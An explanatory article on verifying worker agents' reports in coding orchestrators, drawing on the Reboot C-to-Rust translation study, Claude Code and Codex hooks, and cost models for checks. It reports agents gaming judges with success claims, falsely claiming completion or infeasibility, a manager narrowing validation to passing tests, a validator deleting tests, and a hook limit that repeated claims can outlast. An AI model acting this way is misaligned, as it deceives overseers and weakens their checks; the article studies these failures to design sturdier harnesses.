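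A stricter instruction might have raised that share, but the model could still have failed to follow it in any given case. Opus 4.8, for example, broke a rule it had written for itself about watching pull requests. Instructions are still useful for choices that software can't make in advance, such as what to try in a running program. Even there, Rajasekaran's evaluator became strict only after he corrected its instructions several times.

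### Training it to be skeptical

Training could make an orchestrator skeptical regardless of how its prompt is worded. None of the studies discussed so far trained an orchestrator to doubt its workers and then measured whether it accepted faulty work less often, though model developers may have done so without publishing the results. Anthropic's tests show that models can differ greatly in how honestly they summarize their own failed jobs, but this is little evidence of how they treat another agent's reports.

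Badly designed training could have the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that accepts claims of success without checking the records rewards agents for the claims rather than the work. They describe this happening in Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model learning to predict what an agent's tools would return began adding assurances of success to its predictions. This raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. In another project, SALMON, an assistant added claims that its answers were helpful or perfect, until the researchers introduced a principle against the assistant judging its own performance.

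Training an orchestrator would therefore require scoring the work it merged, using tests that neither it nor its workers could see. The score would have to penalize rejecting good work as well as accepting faulty work, because otherwise the orchestrator could avoid every penalty by rejecting everything. The mix of training jobs would matter too, since an orchestrator trained on jobs where half the reports were false might be far too suspicious of workers that are nearly always right. Developers who use a commercial model usually can't do any of this, so in practice they have to choose between changing the orchestrator's instructions and changing the harness.

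### Holding work back until it passes

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example of the third method. An interpreter is a program that runs programs written in some language, such as JavaScript. Many interpreters are written in C, which lets faulty code read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. Safe Rust, a restricted form of the newer language Rust, prevents most such errors. Translating C to safe Rust often means redesigning large parts of the program.

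Their system, Reboot, ran for between 28 and 90 hours per program, far too long for a person to watch. It consists of several copies of Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The orchestrator, called the manager, decides what each worker does next and can read the code but not edit it. A translator writes the Rust. A validator runs the tests and looks for cheating, such as hard-coded answers. A code reviewer looks for unsafe code and double-checks the validator's results, and a cleanup agent prepares the final commit.

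Reboot first removes features from the C program, a few at a time, until only a very simple version remains. For the JavaScript interpreter mujs, that version can only print text. The translator converts that version to Rust and then restores the features in 16 steps. Each step produces a complete program with its own tests, which can be run before the next step begins.

After each attempt, the worker reports one of five statuses. Wang and colleagues classify what can go wrong by comparing the status with reality:

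| Worker's status | If it is true | If it is false | If it recurs without progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOCKED: cannot continue | Suggest a next step | False blocking: suggest a next step | Suggest something else, or ask a person |
| MORE_WORK: not finished yet | Let the worker continue | Misjudged progress: suggest a next step | Suggest something else, or ask a person |
| DONE: objective met | The checks pass and the work proceeds | False completion: the checks fail and the worker gets the problems | Ask a person |
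| INFEASIBLE: objective impossible | Ask a person | False infeasibility: ask a person | Already with a person |
| ERROR: crash, hang or unreadable output | Resume or restart the worker, or ask a person | Not applicable | Ask a person |

The harness has access only to the first column, so it needs other evidence to tell the true cases from the false ones. For DONE, that evidence comes from a validity check that compiles, tests and reviews the code and ignores the worker's report. For BLOCKED and MORE_WORK, the manager looks at the history of attempts, such as whether more tests pass than before. Software can't easily establish that something is impossible, so INFEASIBLE always leads to a request for help.

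The table also shows that an orchestrator should sometimes doubt its workers' reports of failure. In Quesma's experiment, every delegated attempt at the three refused security tasks failed, but Opus 5 solved them in all six attempts when the author asked it directly. An orchestrator that had reported those tasks as impossible would have been wrong.

In simplified form, the logic is:

```
repeat:
    status = worker attempts the task, using any feedback

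    if status is ERROR:
        resume or restart the worker
        if that fails: ask a person

    else if status is INFEASIBLE:
        ask a person

    else if status is BLOCKED or MORE_WORK:
        compare this attempt with earlier ones
        if there is no progress after N rounds: ask a person
        else: feedback = suggested next step

    else if status is DONE:
        problems = test and review the code    # ignores the report
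        if there are no problems: clean up, commit and stop
        if the worker keeps ignoring them: ask a person
        else: feedback = problems
```

*N* is usually between 5 and 10. Separate software, which the agents can't change, enforces the order of the steps. If the manager tries to start the cleanup before the validator and the reviewer have run, the software rejects the request and prompts the manager to reconsider.

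When Reboot added regular expressions (a way of searching for patterns in text) to mujs, the translator's first version passed 122 of 168 tests. The translator reported MORE_WORK, and the manager let it continue because the number of passing tests kept rising. When all 168 passed, the translator reported DONE. The validator confirmed the result, but the reviewer found 11 compiler warnings, so the work went back. The second review found no warnings, and nobody had needed to intervene.

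A worker on picoc, an interpreter for part of the C language, repeatedly reported statuses that an orchestrator would have been wrong to accept. It first reported that removing all unsafe code was infeasible, until a person overruled it and suggested another approach. It then reported DONE several times while unsafe code remained, and the manager asked for help again.

### What the checks achieved

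All six finished translations passed every test that Reboot used during the work. The researchers also wrote a second set of tests that Reboot never saw, with expected results taken from the original C program. A failure on these tests means the translation behaves differently from the original.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Unseen tests passed | Same, without removing features first | Times a person intervened | Cost |
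|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | 78.8% | 71.9% | 1 | $714 |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 78.6% | 67.5% | 1 | $463 |
| wren | 8,325 | 91.8% | 85.6% | 8 | $950 |
| picoc | 8,486 | 69.5% | 49.0% | 4 | $971 |
| mujs | 17,090 | 74.8% | 65.6% | 4 | $958 |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 61.6% | No working translation | 11 | $1,782 |

The last two columns refer to the full system. The results are impressive for programs of this size, and each intervention took about five minutes. But although every translation passed the validity check, the best one still failed 8% of the unseen tests and the weakest failed 38%.

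The results without feature removal show the same thing. On the five interpreters it completed, this simpler version passed 99% or 100% of the tests available during translation. For mujs, both versions passed all of these tests, so the tests couldn't distinguish the two translations. But on a much larger public JavaScript test suite, the full system passed 83.9% of the tests that the original C program passes, while the simpler version passed only 35.9%. A harness that refuses unverified work is only as strict as its tests, and a second set of tests held back until the end can show how strict those are.

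Wang and colleagues never ran Reboot without its validator and reviewer, so the results don't show how many false completions those agents prevented. They also translated each program only once because of the cost. One of the researchers made the human interventions, and another person might have had to intervene more often.

### How a manager got around the checks

The two failures on pocketpy, an interpreter for part of the Python language, show a weakness in the design. Without the intermediate steps, the translator had to convert all 23,271 lines at once. In the first attempt, it wrote a program that called the original C version. Reboot caught this, but the manager later judged the task too complex and used its option to give up, which no other run had done.

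The researchers removed that option and tried again. This time the manager told the validator and the reviewer to check only the tests that were already passing. Validation still came before review, and review before cleanup, so the software that enforced the order didn't block it. As a safeguard, Reboot then repeated the process with a fresh manager, which did the same thing. The resulting program passed 50 of the 83 tests.

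The software could check that a validator had run, but not what the manager had asked it to validate. If the harness had chosen and run the tests itself, no agent's message could have shortened the list of tests. *PCM* (2026) describes a similar principle for messages between agents in general. A service outside the agent's control signs the record of each tool call, and a result that only the agent reports is treated as an unverified claim.

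The orchestrator behaved well when each step was small but badly when the whole job was too hard. Smaller tasks with their own tests therefore help keep both the orchestrator and its workers reliable.

### Blocking completion in Claude Code and Codex

A developer doesn't need a system as large as Reboot to do some of this. Claude Code and Codex can both run the developer's own scripts, called hooks, at particular moments in a session. According to Anthropic, four of these moments in Claude Code are useful for stopping work from ending too early:

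| Hook | When the script runs | What happens if it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| SubagentStop | A sub-agent has finished responding | The sub-agent continues, with the script's reason as its next instruction |
| TaskCompleted | An agent marks a task as complete, or a teammate ends its turn with tasks still open | The task stays open, and the model gets the script's message |
| TeammateIdle | A teammate is about to stop working | The teammate continues, with the script's message as feedback |
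| Stop | The main agent, here the orchestrator, has finished responding | The orchestrator continues |

OpenAI's *Hooks* describes SubagentStop and Stop hooks for Codex that work in much the same way. For the refund function, a script might be as short as this:

```
#!/bin/bash
# The agents cannot change the files in /protected
if ! pytest /protected/refund_tests >&2; then
    echo "The refund tests fail. Fix the code first." >&2
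    exit 2
fi
```

The exit code 2 blocks completion. The worker can report that every test passes, but the script never reads the report.

If a Stop hook in Claude Code makes the orchestrator continue eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides the next block and lets the turn end. The count resets whenever the orchestrator uses a tool, so an orchestrator that only repeats that it is finished will get past the hook, while one that keeps running commands could continue for much longer. The merge therefore needs a separate gate, such as a required check in continuous integration.

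Some newer sub-agents in Claude Code deliver their report through a special tool before they stop, so a SubagentStop hook runs too late to keep the report from the orchestrator. To check the work first, a developer has to attach the hook script to that tool instead.

A check that fails or is skipped can also let work through. If a Stop hook relies on a tool from a connected server and that tool fails, Claude Code records an error and carries on. Codex skips any hook whose definition has changed until the developer reviews it, which keeps out unwanted scripts but also disables the check in the meantime. Administrators can install hooks centrally in both products, so individual users can't turn them off.

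Claude Code's `/goal` command is a quicker option that takes no programming. The developer describes a condition in words, and a Claude model decides whether the orchestrator has met it. The decision is again a model's judgment, so the command suits goals that no test can express.

### When there is too much doubt

An orchestrator can also be too skeptical. It may repeat checks that have already passed, send back sound work, or never finish. Cim and colleagues measured how much work agents do after they have solved a problem. They saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. In their main experiments, between 35% and 60% of the steps in a typical successful run came after the first correct version. Two newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, had medians of 54% and 36%.

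About half to two-thirds of those extra steps were verification, and most of the rest were further reading. Some of this work was useful, since the agent couldn't see the hidden tests and needed some evidence that its solution worked. The tests also accept some faulty patches, so continuing may occasionally have improved code that had already passed. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken one. An orchestrator that keeps asking its workers to recheck their code gives them more chances to break a correct solution.

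Storing each result with the commit it applies to avoids much of the repetition. If the refund tests have passed on a commit and nothing has changed since, running them again adds little unless the tests are unreliable. The harness should also keep the last version that passed, so it can restore that version if a later edit makes things worse.

In Quesma's experiment, runs with three to five hand-offs between agents succeeded 90% of the time and cost $2.41 each, while runs with six or more succeeded 50% of the time and cost $9.51 each. The author says the orchestrator was delegating the same work again and recommends limiting hand-offs. Difficult tasks probably needed more hand-offs, so a limit alone might mainly save money on runs that would have failed.

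Rejecting sound work wastes time and can lead the worker to damage correct code. When the orchestrator rejects work, it should therefore state which requirement the work fails, the evidence for that failure and the command that reproduces the problem. If it can't provide these, it has reason to check again but not yet to request a repair.

An orchestrator can do more than accept or reject a worker's claim. *Gamma* (2026), a system for controlling robots, uses software to check every claim its agents make and then accept, correct, reject or defer it. A deferred claim has no effect until there is enough evidence, and the robot continues with its previous goal in the meantime. A coding orchestrator could likewise leave a doubtful change unmerged on its branch and let the workers continue with everything that doesn't depend on it.

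### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule helps decide how much checking is reasonable. Let *p* be the chance that the work contains a fault, *d* the chance that the check finds it, *L* the loss avoided by finding it now, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37.24% of reports, and admitted cases took an average of 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity to resolve. If a check finds 80% of faults, it is worth up to

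0.3724 × 0.8 × 12.71 ≈ 3.8 minutes

This is only an illustration. The 80% is an assumption between the shares of unfaithful claims that the baseline and FaithDetector found (60% and 87%). The other two figures come from different samples. The 37.24% includes every report with an unfaithful claim, however minor, while the 12.71 minutes is an average over cases that a developer noticed and objected to. It includes repairs that would have been necessary anyway and leaves out the developer's own time. Using the median of 5.57 minutes instead lowers the limit to about 1.7 minutes.

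The loss matters most for a function like the shop's. Suppose only 2% of changes to the refund code contain a serious fault, but each fault takes ten hours of corrections and apologies to customers. A check that finds 80% of these faults is then worth up to 9.6 minutes per change, even though faults are much rarer.

The rule also explains why repeating a check soon stops paying. If the first check finds nothing, the chance that a fault remains falls to

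*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

In the first example, this lowers it from 37% to about 11%. A second check that finds 80% of the remaining faults would be worth about 1.1 minutes. Rerunning the same tests would find almost none of them, so it would be worth almost no time. An orchestrator with time for a second check should therefore choose a different kind, such as opening the program after the tests pass.

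If a check wrongly rejects 5% of sound work and each false rejection wastes ten minutes, that adds an average of about 0.3 minutes per report (0.6276 × 0.05 × 10). A quick check that often wrongly rejects sound work can therefore take more time overall than a slower, more accurate one.

### When to ask a person

The harness can settle some disputes without a person. If a worker reports that its fix is on the branch and the evaluator can't find it, the harness can look up the commit. A dispute should go to a person when no available check can settle it, or when the workers keep repeating the same arguments.

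Reboot gives some idea of how often this happens. Its manager asked for help 125 times over the six translations. Another agent dealt with 96 of these requests, mostly routine matters such as a badly formatted message or a temporary connection error. The remaining 29 reached a person:

- Ten concerned what the task required, such as whether passing most of the tests was enough.
- Seven concerned the process, such as whether to continue after the limit on rounds.
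- Six involved an agent that had gone wrong. One validator had deleted 21 tests when it should have updated them.
- Three were design decisions, such as which unsafe functions to leave out.
- Three were technical problems, which a restart fixed.

More than half of these interventions only clarified the task or the process, so better instructions at the start might have avoided many of them. The design decisions are different because several answers can be correct and someone has to choose. The deleted tests are a reason to involve a person before an agent weakens any check that its own work or another worker's has to pass.

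For the shop, the orchestrator should ask the developer when the request doesn't make clear what the code should do, or when a worker and a test still disagree after several rounds, since the test may be wrong. It should also ask when an important check needs something the agents don't have, such as access to the live database, and before any step that nobody can undo.

The developer needs enough information to answer without reconstructing the whole job. Suppose a customer pays for a €100 order with €70 by card and a €30 voucher. The worker limits refunds to €70, while the evaluator expects the shop to refund the full €100. A good message would name the commit, state both positions and link to the two test results, then ask whether the shop refunds vouchers in cash. Until the developer replies, the change stays on its branch and the other workers continue working.
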